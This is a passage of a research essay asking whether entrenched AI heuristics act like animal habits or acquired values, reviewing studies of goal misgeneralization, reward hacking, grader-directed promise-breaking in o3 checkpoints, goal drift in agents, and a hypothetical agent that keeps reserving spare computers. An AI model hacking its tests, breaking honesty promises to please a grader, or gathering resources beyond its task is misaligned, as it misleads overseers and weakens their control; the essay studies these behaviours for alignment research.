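This is much like letting a rat taste spoiled pellets away from the lever. An agent that takes the new value into account should go to the goal worth 2.

In a simple grid, an agent that stored a value for each action in each square still headed for the devalued goal, as the cached-value model predicts. An agent that planned with a model of the grid changed course. Two other planning agents failed. One updated only the value of the square it was in, so it never revised its estimates for distant squares. The other predicted two steps ahead but assumed it would keep behaving as it had in training. Both mostly moved back and forth without reaching either goal, so they earned less than the first agent, which still collected a reward of 1. An agent's score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether it is still pursuing the old goal.

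Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two neural-network agents that learn a model of their surroundings. The agents controlled a jointed arm from images and had to move its tip to one of two targets. Neither agent adapted when the reward at one target fell. DreamerV2's model continued to overestimate that reward when it trained on all its past experience. After the experimenters cleared the old experience, the model learned the new value but lost what it had learned about rewards elsewhere.

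Neither failure is good evidence of a habit. In the first case, the agent resembled a rat that has not yet learned that the food is bad. In the second, it had lost the knowledge it needed to choose the other target. PlaNet also has no stored policy, since it chooses each action by searching its model. The experiment did not compare short with long training either, so it cannot show an effect of overtraining.

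### Changing what a language model believes about reward

A related experiment on language models compared different amounts of training and found the opposite of what overtraining does to rats. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints (saved copies) from an OpenAI training run for the reasoning model o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

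The experimenters made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The experimenters then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

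| | Promises broken when the grader is said to reward task completion | Promises broken when the grader is said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. If further training had turned promise-breaking into a habit, these beliefs should have mattered less.

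Across 14 coding evaluations, sensitivity to the grader's preferences rose during training, while sensitivity to differences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. The effect therefore seems specific to the grader, rather than a result of the later checkpoint being better in general at using what it learned from documents.

The documents changed which act the model expected to earn reward, not how much the reward was worth, so this is not quite devaluation. It is more like teaching a rat, away from the lever, that a different response now produces the food. As in devaluation, the model could adjust only by applying new information to an act it had not practiced since receiving it. However, the fine-tuning changed the weights, so it may have affected the act directly. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below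 its original rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty.

The training also involved many tasks and graders, unlike a rat's long practice on one lever. Rats trained with two levers and two foods tend to stay goal-directed, and a model trained on many tasks and graders may similarly learn to work out what each one rewards. The result is evidence against habit in this training run, but it doesn't show what would happen if a model practiced one act for one reward.

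### The agents that ran past the coin

The best-known example of persistent behavior in a network comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. This experiment involved neither devaluation nor extinction.

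"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes agents trained to collect a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When the coin was placed elsewhere during testing, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent remains capable in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. The coin's reward was the same and only its position had changed. The agents' weights were fixed, so they could not learn from missing the coin.

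An agent that ignores the coin will still collect it whenever it is on the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

At least two explanations fit the agents' behavior. The agents may have learned a habit of running right whenever they see a level. Or they may have come to prefer the end wall because reaching it had always come with reward, just as a tone that comes before food can become a conditioned reinforcer. In training, the coin and the wall were both at the right-hand end, so running right, seeking the wall and seeking the coin earned the same reward.

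*CoinRun* also describes an agent that missed the coin and kept jumping against the end wall with the coin visible behind it. This behavior fits both explanations too. An agent with a running habit would keep trying to move right even after the wall had stopped it, while one that preferred the wall would have no reason to leave.

To distinguish a habit of running right from a preference for the distinctive wall, an experimenter could start the agent at the right of a level and put the wall on the left. The agent would move away from the wall if it had the habit and toward it if it preferred the wall. Langosco and colleagues report that their follow-up experiments favored "move right" over "move to the wall." But moving right could be either a habit or a goal. To test this by devaluation, an experimenter would have to make the right-hand end less rewarding without retraining the run toward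 it, then check whether the agent still ran there.

These agents are also harder to interpret because they had an actor and a critic, like the learner in the previous section. The critic learned to associate reward with a location, but the actor did not. The two parts can evidently learn different things from the same rewards, and only the actor chooses actions in a test.

In another of their environments, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and took time to collect. Because the extra keys had lost their value, this test is closer to devaluation than the one with the moved coin. But the agents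 had no experience of useless keys before the test. They may have come to value keys, or may only have learned to pick up any key they saw.

Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of a level learned to collect coins wherever they were. These results suggest that the original agents ran past the coin because their training had not distinguished the coin from its location. They don't show whether more practice makes the running harder to change.

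### Atari agents that failed at easier games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on simplified versions of the Atari games they had learned to play. In one version of Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a road, all the cars stood still. In a version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stopped moving after it returned the ball.

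The researchers compared agents with people on 15 games, using one altered version of each. People's scores rose on 13 of the games. IMPALA, one of the stronger agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of them, and the other standard deep-learning agents did even worse.

A trained agent may persist in a behavior because it still relies on a cue that no longer helps. In the original version of Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can use the paddle's position to judge where the ball will go. When the paddle stops moving, its position becomes misleading, but the agent still uses it.

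The experiment changed only the environment. The points kept their value and the agents' weights were fixed, so the test was more like moving a rat to a new chamber than spoiling its food. The result shows that the agents depended on details of their training games, but their failure could have come from a habit, a learned preference or an inability to recognize the new situation.

The comparison with people was also uneven. People played each altered game for 15 minutes and could learn as they went. They also brought knowledge from outside the game, such as what it means when traffic stops. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the agents had learned narrow rules than that they were more habitual than people.

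### What happens when reward hacking stops paying

The experiment closest to extinction concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5-Coder on programming problems. The tests used for reward had known flaws. For example, a program could pass by returning an object that counted as equal to any answer. A more complete set of tests measured whether the program worked.

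The experimenters counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and no more than 0.1 on the complete ones. After about 180 training steps, 40 percent of solutions were hacks. The experimenters then copied the model and continued training it with different rewards.

When the complete tests determined the reward, hacking fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent. Hacks stopped earning reward while working programs still earned it, so this tests what happens when an alternative becomes better, rather than extinction, in which no act earns reward.

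The speed of the decline agrees with the calculations in the previous section. The training method was GRPO, and at a hacking rate of 40 percent, many groups of answers would have contained both hacks and honest attempts. Hacking might decline much more slowly in a model that almost always hacked, but this experiment didn't include such a model.

After 80 steps with the complete tests, the experimenters brought back the flawed ones. Hacking rose to 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps for the original model. This resembles the fast reacquisition that follows extinction in animals.

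The model had apparently kept some of what it learned. When asked about a fixed set of hacks, it could recognize that the program was wrong, predict that the flawed tests would accept it, and explain why for about 73 percent of them. This figure hardly changed while hacking itself almost disappeared. But the model had never relied almost entirely on hacking, and it always had a rewarded alternative, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an overtrained heuristic would resist extinction.

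In another branch, each solution received a random reward between 0 and 1. This is more like contingency degradation, because reward continued but no longer depended on the act. Hacking fell to between 4 and 7 percent, and the model's knowledge of the flaws also fell, to about 15 percent on the same measure. The equations in the previous section predict no average change in preference when reward is unrelated to the act, so something else must explain the decline. Random updates may have disrupted a skill that depends on producing one of a few precise answers.

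When the experimenters removed some flaws and left others, hacking shifted to whichever flaw remained. Before the shift, the model became better at explaining the remaining flaw when asked. A fixed habit of producing one trick would not explain this, although continued training may have strengthened a new trick as it weakened the old ones. Interfering with the internal activity linked to knowledge of the flaws reduced hacking by 26 percentage points and barely affected coding accuracy. Hacking therefore seems to have depended partly on information about what the tests would accept.

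*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) also suggests that hacking depends on the rewards for other behavior. Two small language models solved problems legitimately for a while before returning to hacking. When the experimenters limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, both models returned to hacking sooner. Hacking earned reward throughout, so its return was not a failure of extinction.

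### When an agent never discovers the change

A behavior can also last because it prevents the agent from learning that circumstances have changed. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes agents trained with distorted rewards. Some of these agents learned to avoid parts of their environment. When the experimenters removed the distortion, some of the unusual behavior disappeared, but the avoidance remained. The agents kept making safe choices that still worked, so they never encountered evidence that the alternatives had improved.

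*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) similarly found that agents that had settled on a route and stopped exploring had trouble discovering a new shortcut if the old route still reached the goal. Another agent, which learned explicit rules about its surroundings, used some shortcuts that DreamerV2 missed.

Neither experiment is a good test of extinction, because the old behavior still brought acceptable results. They do show that an agent can persist in a poor choice without being insensitive to reward. Forcing the agent to try the alternative and then letting it choose again would test whether it persisted because it lacked information about the alternative.

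### Whether longer training makes behavior harder to change

Research on language models has found that more training can make some learned behavior easier to disturb. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. Developers usually train such models on a large body of text, then fine-tune them to follow instructions. After both versions were fine-tuned, the one first trained on 3 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, scored more than 2 percent worse on several benchmarks than the one trained on 2.3 trillion.

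Springer and colleagues trace the problem to the longer-trained model's weights, which had become more sensitive to change, so fine-tuning did more damage to what the model already knew. This is almost the reverse of an overtrained response that resists change.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that models already trained to behave in desired ways tended to revert toward the behavior they had learned in pretraining when they were fine-tuned further. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more text.

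These findings can both be true. Long initial training may leave a model's weights sensitive to later updates and also give the model patterns that return when those updates weaken a newer behavior. But both experiments trained the models on new examples, which can replace old behavior directly. Neither devalued an outcome or withheld a reward, so we can't infer from them whether a longer-trained heuristic would last longer after its reward stopped.

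### Networks that plan or adapt

Networks trained without an explicit model of their environment can still learn to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can trap a box permanently, so planning ahead helps. The agent's designers did not give it a model of the game or a procedure for searching through possible moves.

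The researchers could read the agent's planned moves from its internal activity, including the directions in which it would later push the boxes. When they altered this activity to represent a different plan, the agent's behavior changed to match. The agent also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving, and this benefit appeared in training at about the same time as the plans.

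This is strong evidence that an agent's training method does not determine whether it acts from habit. But Bush and colleagues did not change what the boxes or targets were worth, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent would respond to devaluation. A network could calculate how to reach a goal and still pursue it after it had become worthless.

An earlier experiment shows that a network can also adjust to changes in reward without changing its weights. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained networks with a form of short-term memory on many related tasks. At each step, the network received its previous action and the reward that followed as input. They then fixed the weights and gave the network new versions of the tasks. The network could still learn which choices were rewarded, because its changing internal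 activity carried information about recent rewards.

Such a network could stop choosing an action that was no longer rewarded, even after training had ended. Its behavior would look like extinction, but the learned procedure in its weights would be unchanged. The network can do this only if it receives evidence that the reward is missing and has learned to use that evidence.

### When an instructed subgoal loses its purpose

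Language-model agents can face a similar problem when they receive a temporary goal that serves a larger one. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's lasting goal was to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but it first had to maximize profit until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to return to the original goal and sell its high-emission stocks.

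The test resembles devaluation in that extra profit no longer served its purpose once the fund was large enough, although the agent could still make it. The experimenters also varied how long the agent pursued profit, and so how much practice it got. Unlike the rat's practice at the lever, this practice changed only the text in the agent's context, not its weights. The agent also had to check the size of the fund to know when to switch, so if it failed to switch, it might not have noticed that the fund was large enough.

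All four models departed further from the lasting goal the longer they had pursued profit, but to very different degrees. GPT-4o mini departed substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a misaligned investment in 240 runs, and even after 64 steps its only lapses were small failures to sell old stocks.

The experimenters then tested why the agents drifted. Replacing the profit-making period with long, meaningless text caused little drift, so distance from the original instructions was not the main reason. When they filled the agents' past replies with random text, drift increased with the number of replies. The agents seemed to copy the pattern of their earlier responses, even though those responses had accomplished nothing. Most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant, so the evidence is only suggestive.

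Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with models that were current in 2025, this time making low emissions the temporary goal and profit the lasting one. They measured drift as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in suitable stocks − money in unsuitable stocks) / total budget

An agent with 80 percent of its budget in stocks that suit the current goal and 20 percent in stocks that don't would score 0.2. An agent that follows the goal perfectly would score 0.

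After 32 steps with the temporary goal, the newer models consistently recognized that it had ended, and all but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then showed little drift. More of the models had trouble when they took over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. They typically put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the old holdings. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of 0 within ten steps.

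These models could identify the current goal and used new money to pursue it, so they were not simply pursuing the old goal. Keeping old stocks also differs from a rat's habitual lever pressing, because the agents were failing to undo the results of GPT-4o mini's actions rather than repeating a practiced act.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the goal in the agent's original instructions without announcing the change. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued with the old goal, while GPT and Gemini models switched. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned before acting was much better at switching. The agents that failed to switch had a long record of their own actions toward the old goal. They may have given that record more weight than the altered instructions, or failed to detect the change.

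*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) may explain why the text in an agent's context matters so much. It found that code-writing models repeatedly reread the task description, tracked their progress and selected the next operation, rather than forming the internal signal for the current subgoal once and carrying it forward. If agents do the same in longer tasks, an outdated subgoal could persist because the text still points to it, and removing or correcting that text might be enough to stop the agent from pursuing it.

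The agent's own successes can also become part of this text. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave three models a series of ten word games, with memory of earlier games, in which they could cheat by finding a hidden solution. Models often needed several games to discover the cheat, but once they had used it, they almost always did so again. The researchers call hacking "addictive," but the cheat still worked, so a model that chose whatever wins would also repeat it. A better test of persistence would have made the hidden solution wrong after the model had learned to rely on it.

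## Whether habits or conditioned reinforcers better describe entrenched heuristics

According to the first section's argument from rats to networks, a network's heuristics resemble overtrained responses and so may persist in the same way. The argument's premises about animals are roughly true, but conditioned reinforcers can also survive devaluation, so a heuristic that persists after devaluation resembles both a habit and a conditioned reinforcer.

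Whether the fact that a network keeps gathering resources is evidence of a general drive to gather them depends on what keeps the behavior going. This matters to people worried about AI systems accumulating resources.

### An agent that gathers resources first

Suppose a software agent trains on many programming tasks and earns a reward of 1 for each one it finishes early. Before starting a task, it can run a command that reserves spare computers, which raises its chance of finishing early from 50 to 90 percent. Reserving them reduces its reward by 0.1, so the agent earns 0.8 on average if it reserves them and 0.5 if it doesn't. After enough training, it runs the command at the start of every task.

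The developers then give the agent tasks where finishing early is worth nothing, but it still runs the command every time. This behavior could reflect a habit, an acquired value or goal-directed action.

If it is a habit, the start of a task triggers the command, and the agent doesn't need to want the computers. Policy-gradient training can easily produce this, since it makes rewarded acts more likely without necessarily storing the reason for them. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) describes reward as something that "chisels cognitive grooves" into an agent, which need not pursue reward itself. One of Turner's examples is a rule that runs a grabbing routine whenever trash appears near the center of view. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) of their experiments, gives the example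 of a model that could cheat by always skipping difficult tests of its code, without ever reasoning about reward.

Specific rules of this kind are also faster and more reliable than reasoning from a general goal, which may favor them in training, as Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) note in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*.

If the agent has an acquired value, it treats spare computers as worthwhile in themselves, much as a rat will work for a light that used to come before food. Turner also describes this kind of learning, in which training strengthens computations that steer the agent toward a future where the trash is put away. Such an agent could use any method that achieved this.

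Quintin Pope and Turner developed a similar idea in their shard theory of human values. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, summarizes it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). Shards are influences on decisions that form through reinforcement and become active in particular contexts. When a friend's smile is rewarding, for instance, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. A shard depends on context, as a habit does, but it can favor different acts that lead to the same result.

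The best reason to expect acquired values is that they simplify planning. Rigoli compares them to the subgoals that computer scientists use to break up problems too large to search completely. If a state is useful in most situations, an agent can aim for it without working out each time what it will lead to. This suits an agent trained on many tasks. If every task had its own procedure for obtaining computers, the agent would need a separate habit for each, but a single preference for having computers would cover them all.

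If the agent is goal-directed, it reserves computers because it still expects to benefit from them. It may not have noticed that finishing early no longer counts, or training may have given it a false belief. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that an AI that loses reward for refusing to cheat on a faulty test might come to believe that its developers want it to cheat, rather than come to want to cheat itself. Our agent might similarly believe that its developers always want work finished quickly.

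Varied training also gives some support to this description. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, an agent may have no specific rule for a new training task but still know what would earn a high score. Training then strengthens whatever more general motivation leads it to act on that knowledge. A preference for resources is only moderately general, because an agent must also know when to stop gathering and finish the task. Mallen and Shlegeris note that a hypothetical goal of gathering resources in coding environments would have to combine with other motivations to earn the highest reward.

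Seeking reward directly would not need this supplement. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls reward-seeking a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning about means. Turner was skeptical that reward would become an agent's main goal, but allowed that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward more widely than any task-specific skill. This possibility fits OpenAI's o3 checkpoints, which grew more sensitive to what the grader was said to reward.

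Varied training therefore makes a collection of narrow habits less likely, but it doesn't specifically favor valuing resources. Its effect may also be limited. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that if developers use only a few kinds of reward, an agent could do well with a separate motivation for each.

### Four tests and what they would show

Experimenters could test the agent by devaluing early finishing, continuing training without reward, blocking the old command while offering another way to get computers, or changing the setting. The table shows what the habit and conditioned reinforcer descriptions predict for each test.

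| Test | Habit | Acquired value | Goal-directed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing early loses its worth | Keeps running the command | Keeps running the command | Stops once it knows |
| Training continues without reward | Depends on the training method | Depends on the training method, but other ways of getting computers may weaken too | Stops once it has evidence that reward has ended |
| The command is blocked and a new route offered, with early finishing still worthless | Ignores the new route | Takes the new route | Ignores the new route |
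| The setting changes | Weakens if the usual trigger is missing | Continues wherever the agent recognizes spare computers | Continues wherever the agent expects computers to pay |

#### Devaluing the outcome

A goal-directed agent could compare its options using

value of reserving = P(early with computers) × worth of finishing early − cost

When finishing early is worth 1, reserving is worth 0.8 and not reserving is worth 0.5. When finishing early is worth 0, reserving is worth −0.1 and not reserving is worth 0, so the agent should stop reserving.

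Now suppose the agent also values having the computers at 0.3. Reserving them is then worth 0.2 even when finishing early is worth nothing, so the agent keeps reserving them. An agent with a habit does too. Devaluation can therefore identify a goal-directed agent, but it can't separate a habit from an acquired value. Announcing a higher cost would help separate the two. An agent that values the computers at 0.3 should stop reserving them when the cost exceeds 0.3, whereas an agent with a habit should continue despite the announcement.

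Telling a language model in its prompt that finishing early is now worthless may not work. Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs by fine-tuning instead, because a model might disbelieve an unlikely statement in its prompt, or recognize it as a test and act as it thinks the tester wants. They also set the grader's preference against another party's, since a model might otherwise change a behavior just because the fine-tuning documents had drawn attention to it.

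They also applied the two-copy comparison described earlier to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. The copies differed by 86 percentage points in how often they used a particular coding style, compared with 33 for the original model. The style had nothing to do with cheating, so a narrow habit of cheating would not explain the increase. A version of Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had also trained to reward-hack changed much less. It was a weaker hacker, so the contrast doesn't show that one model had learned a goal and the other a habit.

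Even an agent that stops after devaluation may not be planning. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of how animals and machines predict the future, discusses a method of storing predictions called the successor representation. It records how much each act tends to lead to each later state, and combines that record with what those states are worth now:

value of an act = the sum, over later states, of (how much the act leads to the state) × (what the state is worth)

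An agent that uses the successor representation stops reserving computers as soon as it learns that finishing early is worthless. But if finishing early is still worth something and the agent learns, without running the command, that extra computers no longer speed up the work, it keeps reserving them because its stored record for the command is out of date. As the review notes, devaluation experiments that change only an outcome's value cannot distinguish the successor representation from planning with a full model. A second test that changes what the computers do would help.

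#### Training without reward

We can learn less than we might expect from continuing to train the agent without the reward. As an earlier section showed, a method that stores a policy directly may leave a preference unchanged if no act earns a reward. If the agent keeps reserving computers, the training method may therefore be the reason, regardless of what first led the agent to reserve them.

Experimenters could more easily tell a habit from a conditioned reinforcer if the agent had learned two ways to obtain computers, say the command and a request form. They could continue training with only the command available, then check whether the agent still used the form. If getting computers without reward had reduced the value of having them, the agent should use the form less. A habit of running the command could weaken without affecting use of the form. However, both behaviors might depend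 on some of the same weights, so the experimenters should also measure an unrelated behavior to check whether the training had disrupted the agent more generally.

A goal-directed agent may not need further training to adapt when rewards change. In the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern illustrates this with two networks trained by the same policy-gradient method to choose between a left option that gives a reward and a right option that doesn't. After training stops, the rewards are swapped. One network receives no information about past rewards and continues to choose left. The other receives a history of rewards and, like the networks with short-term memory described earlier, soon switches to the right without any change in its weights.

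This is a serious objection to inferring a habit from the training method alone. Turner restricts the essay's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, but gwern argues that such methods can produce a network that learns and plans for itself. The illustration depends on the second network having experienced swaps during training, since otherwise it would have been unlikely to learn to watch for them. Training on many different tasks is more likely to provide such experience.

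#### Offering a new route

The best test for separating a habit from an acquired value is to disable the command and let the agent get computers in a way it has never used, such as closing idle programs. Experimenters should first make finishing early worthless, because otherwise a goal-directed agent would have good reason to close the programs. They should also offer an equally unfamiliar act that produces something useless, like the second lever in tests of conditioned reinforcement. An agent that closes idle programs but ignores the other act is probably doing so to get the computers.

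An agent that ignores both may have only a habit, or it may be unable to work out the new route. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this problem for tests of goals in general, and first tests what the agent can do. Here, the experimenters could ask the agent to obtain computers by closing idle programs. If it can do so when asked but doesn't otherwise, lack of ability doesn't explain its behavior.

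If training continues during the test, some algorithms can produce conditioned reinforcement in almost exactly the animal researcher's sense. Many actor-critic learners judge an act partly by the situation it leads to:

prediction error = reward + V(next situation) − V(current situation)

Suppose the critic assigns a value of 0.9 to having spare computers and 0.5 to starting without them. When the agent closes idle programs and obtains spare computers, it earns no reward, but the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The actor therefore becomes more likely to close idle programs.

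The reinforcing effect of having computers fades if the experimenters end each trial once the agent has them. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of having computers falls by a tenth each time, while the value of the starting situation moves toward it. The prediction error when the agent gets the computers is positive the first four times, zero the fifth and negative after that. The agent would therefore close idle programs more often at first and then less often. Rats may show the same pattern when they press a lever for a cue that no longer comes with food.

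This process requires a critic that values the intermediate situation. GRPO, the method described earlier that compares groups of answers, has no critic, so obtaining computers would not by itself strengthen the act that produced them. Developers also don't need the critic once training ends. A deployed model could still have an acquired value in a looser sense, if its policy recognizes spare computers and chooses acts that lead to them. Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" in roughly this sense, to mean a pattern that favors whatever acts the system believes will lead to a particular result.

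#### Changing the setting

A habit should weaken in a new setting if its trigger is missing, as overtrained pressing often does in a new chamber. If the agent's habit depends on a particular opening message, changing that message might stop it. If the agent instead values computers, that value should carry over to any setting where it recognizes them. But this comparison is uncertain even in animals. Rigoli notes that nobody has established whether a conditioned reinforcer that has lost its power in one setting regains it in another.

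Experimenters also need to avoid making the task harder when they change the setting. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* changes the layout of a grid in ways that preserve its difficulty. A language model might treat two very different-looking settings as the same, so a habit could survive a change that seems large to a person. The new-route test is less open to this problem because it requires a different action.

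### Why persistence says little about a drive

All three descriptions can explain why the agent keeps reserving computers. A habit persists if its trigger remains. An acquired value persists if nothing has lowered it. A goal-directed action persists if the agent hasn't learned, or doesn't believe, that the action is no longer worthwhile.

Persistence after devaluation is weak evidence of what causes it, as some invented probabilities show. Suppose an agent is initially equally likely to have a habit, to have an acquired value, or to be goal-directed. It would persist 90 percent of the time if it had a habit or an acquired value, and 50 percent of the time if it were goal-directed, since it might have missed the change. If it were then offered a new route, it would take that route 80 percent of the time if it had an acquired value and 10 percent of the time otherwise.

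| | Habit | Acquired value | Goal-directed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After the agent persists | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| After it also takes the new route | 10% | 84% | 6% |

Persistence alone leaves a habit and an acquired value equally likely as explanations, even if the agent persists for thousands of tasks, as long as both predict that persistence equally well.

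A persistent habit is also poor evidence of a general drive for resources. If an agent can gather computers only by running its practiced command, developers can stop the gathering by removing that command. If an agent keeps running a disabled command and ignores an easy alternative, that is some evidence against a drive, because an agent that wanted computers would probably try the alternative.

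Mallen (2026), in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, makes a similar point about reward hacking. Models with different motivations can behave identically in training. A capable model that seeks reward might exploit new ways to get it as they become available, while one with a collection of narrow motivations suited to its training probably won't pursue strategies unlike any it has used before.

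An acquired value is stronger evidence for a drive than a habit is, because it can support new behavior, but it may still be narrow. The agent might value spare computers and have no interest in money, storage or access to other accounts. To test for a general drive, experimenters would have to offer the agent unfamiliar kinds of resources that serve no current purpose.

People may be able to generalize in this way. Rigoli gives the example of someone who has come to value attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to their parents, and who infers a broader value of respecting tradition from these. Rigoli calls this explanation speculative. We can't assume that a network would similarly generalize from valuing computers to valuing resources, though training with many kinds of resources would make this more plausible.

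Asking the agent what it is trying to do may provide some evidence. In the simulated investment fund described earlier, agents temporarily pursued profit before returning to a lasting goal. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) classified the goals they stated at the end. The stated goals generally matched the agents' behavior, and were further from the lasting goal when the temporary phase had been longer. When the only pressure was the switch between goals, models that had drifted almost always described a mixture of the two, so the temporary goal apparently hadn't replaced the lasting one. This drift happened within the agents' context, so it doesn't show that training would produce a lasting value.

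The difference between a habit and a drive also affects what developers should do. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes giving AI systems what they want when providing it takes few resources, so that they have less reason to get around their developers' control. It compares such preferences to hunger. If our agent values spare computers and a limited number satisfies it, supplying them might stop it from reserving more. An agent that reserves computers out of habit would probably run the command anyway, just as overtrained mice kept pressing after drinking their fill.

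### When learned values shape a policy and then drop out

The agent could have started with a goal or an acquired value and ended with a habit. Actor-critic training allows this because the critic's values shape the actor, which can then operate without them. Comments by gwern in *When is reward ever the optimization target* describe a similar process, in which planning is used to train its own replacement. Planning takes a lot of computation, so once it has solved a problem, a designer might replace it with a simple rule that repeats the last choice if recent rewards have been high enough and otherwise switches.

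A network that used this rule would be hard to classify as flexible or habitual. It would stop choosing an option that was no longer rewarded, because the rule takes recent rewards into account, but it would not respond to an announcement that the other option now gave more reward.

To detect this kind of transition in our agent, experimenters could test copies saved at different points in training. If early copies take new routes to spare computers and later ones don't, a value or plan may have given way to a habit. The test should include both agents that practiced a single route and agents that practiced many. An agent for which one command always worked could keep earning reward without recognizing the computers, while one that had to obtain them in a different way each time would still need some way to identify them.

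An AI can also keep pursuing a means after losing the goal it served. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an AI that pursues reward in training only to gain influence for some long-term purpose. Because training only requires it to get reward, its other tendencies might fade, and it could end up pursuing reward for its own sake. The same process could lead an AI that acquired spare computers as a means to value them for their own sake, but it could equally leave only a habit of issuing the command it practiced.

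The original goal might instead remain available. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a system with a general goal can use quick rules in familiar situations, as long as it knows when to override them. Overtrained rats seem to still know what the lever produces, and that knowledge can regain control of their behavior after a surprise. So if an agent ignores a new route during routine work, experimenters should check again after making it obvious that the old command has failed. If the agent then finds another way to get computers, it has more than a habit, even if a habit usually controls its behavior.

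### Whether the terms fit networks at all

Some researchers would question any attempt to classify the agent. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It distinguishes two approaches. One is to attribute goals when doing so helps predict behavior, but this gives no reason to choose between two descriptions that predict the same behavior. The other is to look for internal states that correspond to goals, which assumes that the network contains distinct goals.

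Mallen and Shlegeris say that a system's motivations are only a model of its behavior, and acknowledge that their definition can fit any behavior. Under that definition, we could say that an agent that habitually runs the reserve command whenever a task begins wants to run it. Every habit would then count as a motivation, and the distinction between habits and values would depend on whether the agent seeks an act or a result.

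The tests avoid much of this difficulty because they compare specific predictions. What we call an agent's motivation doesn't affect whether it stops after devaluation or takes a new route to computers. Psychologists also define rats' habits by a test, and they use the term despite disagreeing about what a habit stores. We can use "habit" the same way for networks, without implying that they contain anything like a dorsolateral striatum.

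A harder version of the objection is that one network may give different results in different situations. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, since a model might reason about graders in programming tasks and rely on simpler rules in ordinary conversation. Our agent might similarly reserve computers out of habit in routine tasks but plan carefully in unfamiliar ones. A claim that it "has a habit" should therefore specify the situations that experimenters tested.

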